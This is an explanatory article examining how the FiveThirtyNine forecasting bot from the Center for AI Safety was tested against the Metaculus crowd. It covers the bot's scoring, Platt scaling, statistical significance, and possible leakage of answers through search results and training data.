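# How FiveThirtyNine was tested against the Metaculus crowd

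## What did CAIS claim, and how was the test set up?

FiveThirtyNine is a forecasting bot from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit that works on the risks of artificial intelligence. A user types in a question about the future, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and the bot returns a probability. It runs on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. CAIS put the bot online in September 2024 with a blog post and a four-page technical report titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, which was also the report's claim.

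In the blog post *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rated the bot above experienced human forecasters and roughly level with crowds of them, sometimes ahead. They concluded that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine." They offered this as an answer to Nate Silver, the election forecaster who founded FiveThirtyEight, which is presumably the source of the bot's name. In a podcast interview recorded in July, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), Silver was asked how long AI would need to reach superhuman forecasting. CAIS quotes his reply as "15 or 20 [years]." CAIS announced its bot 18 days after the episode came out.

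CAIS's evidence was a single test, in which it ran the bot on 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already on record. The bot reached 87.7% ± 1.4 accuracy, and the Metaculus crowd reached 87.0%. Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director and a co-author, concluded that AI forecasters "will soon automate most prediction markets". The line appeared in press articles such as The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*.

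### The crowd on Metaculus

Members of the public submit predictions in Metaculus tournaments, where they compete for prizes and build up a track record, according to *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), a study that entered GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in one of them. A typical question has a Yes or No answer, written criteria for deciding the answer, and a closing date. Forecasters give a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus combines these probabilities, giving more weight to recent ones, into a community prediction, which is the "crowd" forecast that the bot had to match.

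Why should a crowd be hard to beat? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose an event happens, and one forecaster had put it at 60% and another at 90%. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average. The mean of their forecasts, 75%, has a squared error of only 0.0625. The saving of 0.0225 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, and the same identity holds for any number of people:

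squared error of the mean forecast = mean squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

So a plain average never does worse than its members do on average, and it gains more when they disagree more. The community prediction is not a plain average, so the identity is only a guide to it. The best member could still beat the average, and whether that happens is an empirical question. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users consistently beat combinations of only the best 5, 10 or up to 30, ranked by past scores. Matching the crowd on a fair test would therefore be a real achievement.

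### How the bot makes a forecast

The bot is mostly a long prompt around an ordinary language model. Phan and colleagues walk through it with the question of whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election:

1. The prompt casts GPT-4o as an AI that is superhuman at forecasting.
2. The model writes a series of search queries, and a search engine returns news and opinion articles.
3. From these articles and from what it absorbed in training, the model compiles a summary of key facts.
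4. It lists reasons why the answer might be Yes and reasons why it might be No, and weighs each by strength and salience.
5. It combines the reasons, with a correction for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, and writes down a tentative probability.
6. It checks that number for sanity, moves it up or down after further reasoning, and gives a final one. For Trump this was 52%.

CAIS did not fine-tune GPT-4o, meaning it did not train the model further on forecasting questions. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* describes the system as two GPT-4o prompts with the most basic retrieval. FutureSearch is a company that works on AI forecasting, and it declares its conflict of interest. It also notes that CAIS adjusted the model's probabilities with a formula for the test, a step missing from the list above.

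CAIS disclosed several weaknesses. The bot gives a probability even when the question makes no sense. It can't account for events that appear in neither its training data nor any article, such as a story reported only on X. It also does poorly on recent events and on questions that are about to resolve. Using only its training data, GPT-4o treated Joe Biden as still in the presidential race, an error that only newer articles could correct.

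### Testing on questions with known answers

A test on future events takes months, because the tester has to wait for them to happen. CAIS used a quicker method called retrodiction, or backtesting, in which the tester picks questions that have already resolved and tries to withhold all information from after some past date. Human forecasters cannot practice this way. For example, nobody can now estimate how likely the Soviet collapse looked in 1980 without knowing how it ended. But a language model's training data stops at some date, so in principle the model has no information about what came later.

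The technical report credits the method to Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. Mazeika and Hendrycks co-wrote both papers. Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and paired them with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles, sorted by publication date. When forecasting for a given day, a model could use only articles from that day or earlier. The best model tested got 65% of true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

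CAIS took the same approach but implemented it differently. The first safeguard was the model's knowledge cutoff, which Phan and colleagues give as October 2023; all 177 questions resolved after that. The second was a date limit on the articles. Zou and colleagues had used a frozen archive, but CAIS's bot searched the live web and, according to the technical report, relied on the search engine's own date filter to exclude later articles. Both safeguards had to work for the result to mean much, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of leakage make such results hard to trust.

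According to the technical report, the crowd and the model had the same amount of recent information. For that to be true, CAIS must have used the community prediction from the date of the bot's article cutoff. Even then, the match is loose, because a community prediction includes forecasts that people made days or weeks earlier and never updated, whereas the bot searches for news right up to the cutoff. A commenter on FutureSearch's review argued that if the crowd does well partly because it favors recent forecasts, a bot with fresh news may match it just by being up to date. The crowd also has an advantage, since people on Metaculus can use sources that the bot never retrieves.

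### The 177 questions

Judged on size alone, CAIS's set of 177 questions is small but not absurd. Critics quickly compared it with the 48,754 questions that Halawi and colleagues had gathered earlier that year from five platforms (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold). That comparison is somewhat unfair to CAIS because the larger number is a raw collection. Halawi and colleagues removed ill-defined questions and thinly traded markets, kept only yes-or-no questions, and ended up with 5,516. They used most of those to train and tune their system and tested it on 914, of which 275 came from Metaculus.

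The larger difference is in what a reader can find out. Halawi and colleagues tested only on questions that opened after their models' cutoff and discarded any that straddled it. CAIS required only that a question *resolve* after the cutoff, so one that opened in August 2023 and resolved in December would have qualified. Halawi and colleagues also published the rule that fixed their forecast dates. They made up to five forecasts per question, the *k*th of them falling

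(length of the question's window in days − 1)^(*k*/5)

days after the opening. For a window of 70 days, about their average, this gives forecasts on roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. They deliberately did not count back from the day of resolution. A question of the form "Will this happen by June?" resolves early only if the thing happens, so a forecast date that depends on the resolution date already carries a hint of the answer.

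Much less information is available about CAIS's set. According to comments on a Manifold prediction market about whether the claim had substantive flaws, the selected questions each had at least about 20 forecasters. One critic thought this was too few to benefit from the wisdom of crowds, but that worry seems overstated. If forecasters' errors were independent, averaging 20 forecasts would remove 95% of the variance that comes from individual noise. Real errors are not independent, but adding more people does little to reduce the errors they share. The critic also worried that the 20 may not have kept their forecasts current, which is harder to dismiss.

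Neither the announcement nor the published accounts of the technical report explain how CAIS got from all the Metaculus questions that resolved in those months to these 177. Nor do they break the set down by topic. Two further gaps bear directly on the score:

- *The share that resolved Yes.* If, say, 80% of the questions resolved No, a forecaster who always leaned No would be 80% accurate without knowing anything. Zou and colleagues dealt with this by rewording questions into their negations until true and false answers balanced.
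- *The time between forecast and resolution.* Zou and colleagues found that crowds become more accurate as the closing date approaches. Their 92% is for the last crowd forecast before closing. Halawi and colleagues, averaging over dates spread across each question's life, got 77.0% for the crowd. CAIS's 87.0% lies between the two, which says little about its timing because the questions differ as well.

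The CAIS report is unclear about how many forecasts each score is based on. It mentions five forecasts, which FutureSearch first read as the forecasts of five random Metaculus users, and FutureSearch accused CAIS of using a weak baseline. Readers objected that CAIS had more likely run the bot five times and averaged the results, and FutureSearch withdrew the accusation.

### Did Israel attack Iran before May 2024?

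CAIS named one question from the set. The bot had to estimate how likely Israel was to attack Iran before May 1, 2024, and Phan and colleagues say this did not happen. But on April 19, 2024, Israel struck deep inside Iran, near the city of Isfahan, in apparent retaliation for an Iranian drone and missile attack a few days earlier (RUSI, *Why Iran may accelerate its nuclear program, and Israel may be tempted to attack it*, 2024).

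The explanation is almost certainly that CAIS's description left out the word "deadly." The question that fits it is Metaculus's *Will Israel carry out a deadly attack within Iran before May 1, 2024?*, which drew 188 forecasters, had a community prediction of 1%, and resolved No. Iran reported no casualties from the Isfahan strike. A companion question by the Metaculus user lbiii (2024), *Will Iran carry out a deadly attack within Israel before May 1, 2024?*, also resolved No, even though Iran had fired on Israel on April 13 and 14 and wounded people there. Metaculus had set an even more explicit threshold in an earlier question, *Will Israel carry out and explicitly acknowledge a deadly attack on Iran before 2024?* (2023), which also resolved No. Its criteria, preserved in a mirror under the same title, required at least five Iranian deaths.

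The answer changes to Yes if the strike doesn't have to be "deadly". Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 October 2024, will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) execute a military strike...* counted any strike by the Israeli military on Iranian territory except cyberattacks and covert killings. It closed as Yes, with a closing time less than an hour after the Isfahan strike began. The final crowd forecast was 61%.

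So Metaculus's resolution looks sound, and the error is in CAIS's summary of it. The error could still have affected the bot's score, depending on which wording the bot received, which CAIS does not specify. If the bot had seen the loose version along with news of the strike, it should have answered close to 100%, and that answer would have been marked wrong, lowering its score.

Each of the 177 questions is worth 0.56 percentage points of accuracy. If the bot and the crowd are on the same side of 50%, changing a question's answer moves both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If they are on opposite sides, one score rises and the other falls, and the gap shifts by 1.13 points. With scores that use the full probability, changing the answer can alter the gap even when both are on the same side. Suppose the crowd gives 1% and a hypothetical bot gives 10%. If the answer is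 No, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, a small win for the crowd. If the answer is Yes, they are 0.98 and 0.81, and the bot wins by a much wider margin.

The example also shows how much the unstated forecast date can matter. Lbiii's companion question opened on April 10, and by April 13 another user, NMorrison (2024), in *Israel Deadly Attack on Iran Before May 2024?*, had built a conditional question on the Israeli one. The Israeli question therefore probably opened around then and ran for about three weeks, with the Isfahan strike in the middle. Before April 19, a forecaster had to judge whether Israel would retaliate and how hard; from April 20, they had to judge whether a second, deadlier strike would follow within eleven days.

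## What do the reported scores show?

CAIS stated its main result, 87.7% against 87.0%, in terms of accuracy, which ignores most of the information in a probability. Accuracy usually means the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%. Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to Yes, and let y be the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. As Paleka and colleagues define it, each forecast first becomes a verdict q, which is 1 if p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Then, over n questions,

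accuracy = (number of questions with q = y) / n

The more common measure in this field is the Brier score, which keeps the probability:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters predict ten events, all of which happen. The first gives each event a 51% chance and the second gives each a 99% chance. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but their Brier scores are 0.2401 and 0.0001. If one event had not happened, both would have had an accuracy of 90%, even though the second forecaster had been almost certain it would happen and the first had been close to undecided.

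Accuracy also gives forecasters no reason to report what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports r, their expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r = p, so they get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. A score with this property is called "strictly proper", which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains in much the same way. Accuracy isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects to be right 70% of the time whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

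CAIS's blog post does not define its accuracy figure. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a reader asked what it meant and whether it corresponded to a proper score. Another guessed, probably wrongly, that it was the average probability the forecaster had put on the actual outcome. A well-calibrated forecaster with the crowd's Brier score, about 0.095, would get only about 81% on that measure, well below the 87.0% that CAIS reported for the crowd. The measure would also be worse, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%.

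Neither measure is very informative unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a perfect record at predicting whether the sun will rise, which is unimpressive. A commenter on LessWrong made the same point about Brier scores with coins and dice. Without any insight beyond the odds, a forecaster scores 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on whether a twenty-sided die will land on a given number. The bot's scores are therefore informative only when compared with the crowd's scores on the same 177 questions.

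### The bot led on Brier score only after scaling

The technical report also included Brier scores, which the blog post left out. The bot scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952, so by this better measure the bot was slightly behind. CAIS then used Platt scaling to correct the bot's probabilities but not the crowd's. This brought the bot's score to 0.0934, slightly ahead of the crowd's.

Platt scaling replaces each probability p with

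p′ = σ(a · logit p + b)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns the result back into a probability. If b is 0, the formula raises the odds to the power a. Take a = 1.5 and a forecast of 80%. The odds are 4 to 1, and 4 to the power 1.5 is 8, so the new odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%. An a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and an a below 1 pulls them in. A b other than 0 shifts everything towards Yes or No.

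This adjustment helps if the original forecasts were too close to 50%. If events that the bot puts at 80% happen 90% of the time, moving the forecast to 89% improves the expected Brier score from 0.100 to 0.090. If they happen 80% of the time, the forecast was already right, and the same move worsens the score from 0.160 to 0.168. With b = 0, no forecast crosses 50%, so accuracy stays the same.

There is good reason to expect a language model to be underconfident. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models give overly cautious probabilities. A model may give 60% when 85% would be justified, or stop at 95% on a settled matter because something unexpected might happen. It is legitimate to correct a known bias, and fair to treat the correction as part of the bot.

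But it is unclear how CAIS chose its values of a and b, and this matters when the lead is only 0.0018. The usual approach is to choose the values that best fit a set of resolved questions. If CAIS fitted them on the same 177 questions, the bot's score would look better than it should. A rough textbook approximation for this bias is 2kv/n, where k is the number of fitted values, v is the variance left in the outcomes (here about 0.09) and n is the number of questions. With two fitted values and 177 questions, the bias is about 0.002, roughly the size of the bot's lead.

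Even holding out data does not always solve the problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes fitting the formula on all forecasts except the one being corrected. It warns that the results may still be optimistic, because other forecasts on the same question can remain in the fitting data. CAIS had five forecasts per question, so its test could have had the same flaw if forecasts on one question were split between the fitting and test data.

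Alur and colleagues tested several ways of setting the amount of scaling on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested scaling with a fixed value of a = √3, about 1.73, on a different set of forecasts.

| Test | Source of the scaling values | Brier before | Brier after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
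| CAIS | Unclear | 0.0999 | 0.0934 | −0.0065 |
| Alur and colleagues | Fixed, a = √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | −0.0064 |
| Alur and colleagues | Other questions in the same benchmark | 0.1140 | 0.1071 | −0.0069 |
| Alur and colleagues | Questions from Halawi and colleagues | 0.1140 | 0.1104 | −0.0036 |
| *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* | Fixed, a = √3 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 | +0.0025 |

CAIS's gain is therefore unremarkable, and it doesn't suggest that CAIS fitted the formula on its own test questions. But the bot had to improve by more than 0.0047 to pass the crowd. The gain that Alur and colleagues got from values fitted on a separate dataset would have been too small, and in the last test scaling made the results worse.

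FutureSearch proposed checking whether the bot would still beat the crowd if the crowd's forecasts were adjusted in the same way. Alur and colleagues agree that a fair comparison arguably requires this, and they ran the check for their own system. Their human baseline was the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those forecasts did best with a = 1.72, almost the same value they used for the AI, so human groups can be underconfident too. The AI still did better than the superforecasters after their forecasts were adjusted with that value.

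Nobody appears to have published this check for CAIS's 177 questions. The Metaculus crowd would need to improve by just over 0.0018 to retake the lead, less than a third of the bot's improvement. Scaling might not achieve this, since the community prediction may already be well calibrated, in which case scaling would make it worse.

### A lead of about one question

The accuracy gap of 0.7 percentage points is about 1.2 questions out of 177. Chance alone moves such scores by much more. If a forecaster has an 87% chance of being right on each of 177 independent questions, the standard error of their accuracy is

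√(0.87 × 0.13 / 177) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A different draw of equally hard questions could easily have moved either score by that much.

The gap is a little more stable than this suggests, because the bot and the crowd answered the same questions and both tend to miss the hard ones. Only questions on which their forecasts fell on opposite sides of 50% affect the gap, and CAIS has not published how many there were. If there were 15 and the two were equally skilled, the standard error of the gap would be √15, or about 3.9 questions, which is three times the gap that CAIS found. If there were only one or two and the bot got them all right, two equally skilled forecasters would produce that result by chance half the time for one question and a quarter of the time for two.

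The Brier gap is no firmer. To test it, one takes the difference between the two squared errors on each question and asks how much those differences vary. CAIS has not published them, so assume a standard deviation of 0.2. For a gap of 0.0018 to count as significant at the usual 5% level, the test would need about

(1.96 × 0.2 / 0.0018)² ≈ 47,000 questions

That is nearly as many as Halawi and colleagues had in their raw collection. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the number would still be about 12,000. Under the first assumption, the standard error on 177 questions is 0.015, so the bot's lead after scaling is about an eighth of one standard error. Its deficit of 0.0047 before scaling is also well within the noise, so it doesn't show that the bot is worse than the crowd.

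Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It compared a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event with others whose forecasts contained random noise. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill produced a statistically significant result less than half the time. With 50 questions, the worst forecaster in the simulation beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. These were ideal conditions, with independent questions. Real questions are often correlated, as several questions about the same war would be, which means a test of them contains less information than its size suggests.

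CAIS's blog post does not explain the "± 1.4" after the bot's 87.7%. It is too small to be the standard error from the choice of questions, which is 2.5 points. It is most likely a measure of how much the score varied when CAIS ran the bot several times on the same questions. The technical report describes the procedure: "For each question, we sample 5 forecasts. All metrics are averaged across these forecasts."

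FutureSearch first took these to be five Metaculus users, but dropped that reading after a reader pointed out that Metaculus already provides the crowd forecast. Readers still disagreed about whether CAIS had averaged the bot's five probabilities and scored the result, or had scored each forecast and averaged the scores.

The reported scores suggest that the bot's five runs were scored separately. With one final answer on each of the 177 questions, the bot could not have scored 87.7%, because 155 correct answers would be 87.6% and 156 would be 88.1%. Five runs produce 885 answers, and 776 correct ones would be 87.7%. The crowd's 87.0% matches 154 correct out of 177, as expected with one community prediction per question.

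If this is right, CAIS missed an easy improvement, since averaging a bot's repeated forecasts improves accuracy, as averaging a crowd's forecasts does. In a test by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. A similar gain would have nearly closed the bot's gap to the crowd without any scaling. So the bot may have been somewhat better than its raw score indicates, although 177 questions are too few to tell.

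### Is matching the crowd superhuman?

CAIS argues from two premises, that the bot performs about as well as the crowd and that crowds are mostly superhuman. To support the first, a test has to set in advance how large a difference in performance would matter, and then rule out anything larger. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will fail to find one between almost any two forecasters.

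CAIS's test was too imprecise to show whether the scaled bot matches the crowd or is clearly worse. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.2, a 95% confidence interval for the Brier gap runs from the bot being 0.031 better than the crowd to its being 0.028 worse. For comparison, Halawi and colleagues treated a difference of more than 0.02 as large, and their own system trailed the crowd by 0.03.

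A careless choice of margin can also make the test meaningless. FutureSearch found an example in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a study by Schoenegger and colleagues that counted forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard it was equivalent to someone who answered 50% to every question.

The second premise depends partly on the definition of "superhuman". CAIS used the word to mean around crowd level in accuracy, and it denied claiming that the bot was better than people in every respect. It compared the bot to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman at ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, even though people can fool them with specially altered images. CAIS also acknowledged that the bot's probabilities are not always consistent with one another, that nobody had tested it on financial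 markets, and that it was "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways". On LessWrong, CAIS softened the announcement slightly, calling the bot superhuman only "in a similar sense" to crowds.

The ImageNet analogy is fair in one respect, since an AI can be better than people on average and still make mistakes that no person would make. But Paleka and colleagues argue that doing well on ImageNet does not show that a model's vision matches a human's in general. They add that there is even less evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to other questions.

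FutureSearch proposed a stricter standard, under which a superhuman forecaster should consistently outperform the crowd on a large number of randomly selected questions from a good forecasting platform, and one that only matches the crowd is "human-level". By these definitions, CAIS's result would have shown the bot to be only human-level, even if the result had been completely sound. A commenter replied that this bar is unfairly high because the crowd forecast is routinely superhuman. FutureSearch agreed that the bar is high, but answered that a few especially keen and capable people roughly match the crowd, and that the researchers claiming superhuman forecasting had chosen the comparison themselves.

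The commenter has a point that if almost no individual can match the crowd, an AI that does is better than almost everyone, and calling it merely human-level would be odd. But some groups of people forecast much better than others, so "the crowd" is not a fixed standard. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1035 for the median member of the public, 0.0965 for the market price and 0.0740 for the median superforecaster, with each median taken question by question. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found a similar pattern on 464 Metaculus questions, where newer language models appeared to beat the human crowd's Brier score but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

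Readers who see the word "superhuman" probably won't think of these distinctions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Scott Alexander complained that some researchers had invented "finicky definitions" of above-human performance that even mediocre AIs could meet.

CAIS also claimed, more modestly, that its bot was better than experienced individual forecasters. The reported scores do not test this directly, because they include no individual's results. FutureSearch's view was not far from this claim. It was fairly confident that the autonomous AI forecasters of 2024 could be better than average or even experienced human forecasters, but it thought it very unlikely that any of them came close to the crowd, or to the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus.

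## Could the bot have seen the answers?

The scores measure forecasting only if FiveThirtyNine had no access to information about what happened after each forecast date. Researchers call such access leakage. Critics showed that both of CAIS's safeguards, the date filter and the knowledge cutoff, were less reliable than the report assumed. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much leakage raised the bot's score. Paleka and colleagues, who made the fullest case against tests of this kind, say they have no proof that accounting for the flaws they found would lower the performance claimed for AI forecasters.

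### Articles that change after publication

Publishers often update a web page without changing its date. Soon after the announcement, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. On this first try, the top result was dated August 11, 2022, but its text included updates from April 19, 2024, the day of the Isfahan strike. He then read the bot's code, which looked for an article's date in hidden labels in the page's source. This page's label gave the 2022 date, so by his reading, the bot would have accepted the whole text.

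Habryka later corrected himself, saying that the code also checked for labels recording when a page was last updated, though he guessed that these were unreliable. FutureSearch also doubted the check's reliability, because it appeared to depend on Google's indexing and a simple pattern-matching script. One of the CAIS report's authors replied to critics that his filtering of leaky articles was stricter than they had assumed. Paleka and colleagues describe a filter that discarded articles obviously containing information from after the forecast date.

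Habryka showed that Google's date filter fails, but not that FiveThirtyNine read the page he found. His cutoff date was also about six months before the Israeli question probably opened. A leak might even have made the bot's forecast on that question worse, because news of the strike would have pushed it towards Yes, and Metaculus resolved the question as No.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this problem is and names the CAIS report among the work that relied on date filters. The researchers took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set Google's date filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about the answer.

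| What the page revealed from after the cutoff | Share of pages | Questions with at least one such page |
|---|---|---|
| At least something on the topic | 11.8% | 98.5% |
| At least a weak hint | 8.3% | 94.1% |
| At least a major signal | 3.1% | 71.0% |
| The answer itself | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The model's grades are imperfect. Two people graded 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same grade 76% of the time, counting the two lowest grades as one. Most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

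Some of the leaks would have been hard for CAIS's code to catch. One page was labeled as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a check of update labels would have missed it. Another page was a 2016 article with nothing new in its main text, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A filter that reads the text for later events might catch both. It would be less likely to catch a timeline of US-Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentions no war, even though that omission answers a question about whether there would be a war by 2024.

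CAIS's filter can also inflate the bot's measured accuracy by removing misleading articles. Suppose an article in March reports that a peace deal is close, the deal collapses in April, and the publisher adds a paragraph about the collapse. Someone forecasting in March would have read the original version and might have been misled. The filter removes the whole article because of the April paragraph, so the bot never sees the misleading evidence that the human forecasters had to deal with. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes a forecaster look better than it is. The filter can also remove articles that were right from the start, so the net effect favors the bot only if publishers update articles more often when events prove them wrong. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

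### Search rankings shaped by later events

The choice of articles could leak information even if no article ever changed. Google ranks old pages with today's algorithm and links. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that if Israel attacked Iran, older articles predicting an attack would rise in the results, while those that dismissed the idea would sink or disappear. A bot that reads the top results would then lean towards the right answer without seeing anything written after the cutoff. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the announcement thread, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, made the same argument about a possible Israeli invasion of Lebanon.

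Paleka and colleagues looked for traces of this by searching for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, a year before the attack on the US Capitol made the date famous. One of the top results was misdated, but another was an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little connection to the date apart from the events of 2021. A search for "wuhan", restricted to before December 2018, prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with COVID-19. They present such cases only as strong hints, because nobody can rerun Google's 2018 rankings to compare.

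CAIS's defense that it filtered articles strictly does not address this problem, because the articles are old and the later knowledge comes from the search tool that selects them. A search tool that uses no later knowledge, such as one that only matches words, would fix this but would probably find worse articles.

A little evidence suggests that the effect may be modest. In a forecasting experiment on 93 questions, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model only the pages from their Google searches that contained nothing from after the cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.242, compared with 0.244 without any pages. If the ranking alone had revealed much about the outcomes, these pages should have helped more. But the experiment used only one model and was not designed to test rankings, so it does not rule out an effect on FiveThirtyNine.

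### GPT-4o's real cutoff

Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier forecasting study, disputed the October 2023 cutoff that CAIS relied on. He reported that the model could name Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's successor as Speaker of the House. Johnson took the post in late October 2023, and Halawi said the Metaculus dataset included a question about this.

The example is weaker than it looks because it dates from late October, and training data running to the end of that month would include news about Johnson without breaking the stated cutoff. It is also unclear whether CAIS scored the bot on that question. The reports about November matter more because that month falls after the cutoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, commenters, especially the AI researcher Neel Nanda, found that the model behind the bot seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023.

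Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by asking when President Biden met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction stating that its knowledge ran to November 2023 and asked again, it gave the correct date and place, November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. But the press had reported in early October that a meeting was planned, so the model could have guessed the date.

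GPT-4o could plausibly have some information from after its published cutoff. Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer. The date may also cover only the main body of training text, while examples that the developer collects later to teach the model which answers people prefer can contain newer facts. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research showing that models' stated cutoffs often don't match the information they have.

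A prompt can't fix the problem either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. It compared models told to ignore everything after a certain date with models that had no later knowledge, and found a 52% gap in performance. The instruction failed even when the model's written reasoning didn't mention later events. So GPT-4o's training could have influenced FiveThirtyNine's probabilities even if the bot's reasoning showed no sign of it.

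This route would mainly affect questions that resolved soon after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months, so a question about April 2024 would have been fairly safe. CAIS could test for this by separately scoring the questions that resolved in late 2023. If the bot did much better against the crowd on those than on later ones, leaked knowledge would be a likely reason. With 177 questions, though, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

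### Questions that give away their answers

A question's inclusion in a set of resolved questions can hint at its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester includes it in a set of resolved questions in 2025, the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. But when a question resolves long before its deadline, the answer is usually Yes. For example, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" resolved in 2023, the answer would be Yes.

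Paleka and colleagues report that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another benchmark. At those rates, about 7 or 18 questions in CAIS's set would have resolved early. The actual number is unknown without the list of questions.

To exploit this, though, the bot would have had to infer that it was being tested on resolved questions, and nothing in the published descriptions of its prompt suggests that it did. The Platt scaling could still have shifted every forecast slightly towards Yes if early resolutions gave the set an unusually high number of Yes answers and CAIS chose the scaling values on questions selected in the same way. This is possible but probably unlikely.

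CAIS avoided a more serious version of the problem by using questions that people had asked at the time. Some researchers instead write questions afterwards from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts.

### Copying the crowd

The bot might also have matched human forecasters by reading their forecasts. News articles quote betting odds, and prediction sites publish their numbers online, so both can end up in search results or training data. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question about AI and the International Math Olympiad on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model answering that question could repeat the market's probability.

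The crowd's forecasts were public at the time, so a bot that read them would not be using information from the future. People on Metaculus can also see the crowd's number before they enter their own. Reading the forecasts would not invalidate the bot's measured accuracy, but it would undercut the comparison, since Phan and colleagues describe the crowd's probabilities as "arrived at independently". A bot that copies the crowd will match it on any test, but would be of little use on a question that nobody else has forecast.

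Copying would not even have to be precise. If a bot reports the crowd's probability plus a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation s, then

expected Brier score of the bot = Brier score of the crowd + s²

Before scaling, FiveThirtyNine trailed the crowd by 0.0047, which corresponds to an s of about 0.07. A bot with no insight that copied the crowd to within about 7 percentage points would have got the same score, but so could a bot that reasoned well by itself. To tell which happened, we would need to check whether the articles FiveThirtyNine retrieved contained forecasts, and whether it did worse when they didn't.

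The same concern applies to newer systems. Stewart notes in *Ben Stewart's Quick takes* that the top language models on ForecastBench have access to the crowd forecast, and he worries that this accounts for much of their performance. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving every model the crowd forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

### How much could leakage have raised the score?

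A single leaked answer would have been enough to produce a lead as small as the one CAIS reported. If the bot would have given 40% to an event that happened, and an article revealing the outcome moved it to 95%, its squared error would fall from 0.36 to 0.0025. Averaged over 177 questions, that improves the Brier score by 0.0020, more than the bot's lead of 0.0018 after scaling. The same leak would also add 0.56 percentage points to the bot's accuracy, most of its 0.7-point lead.

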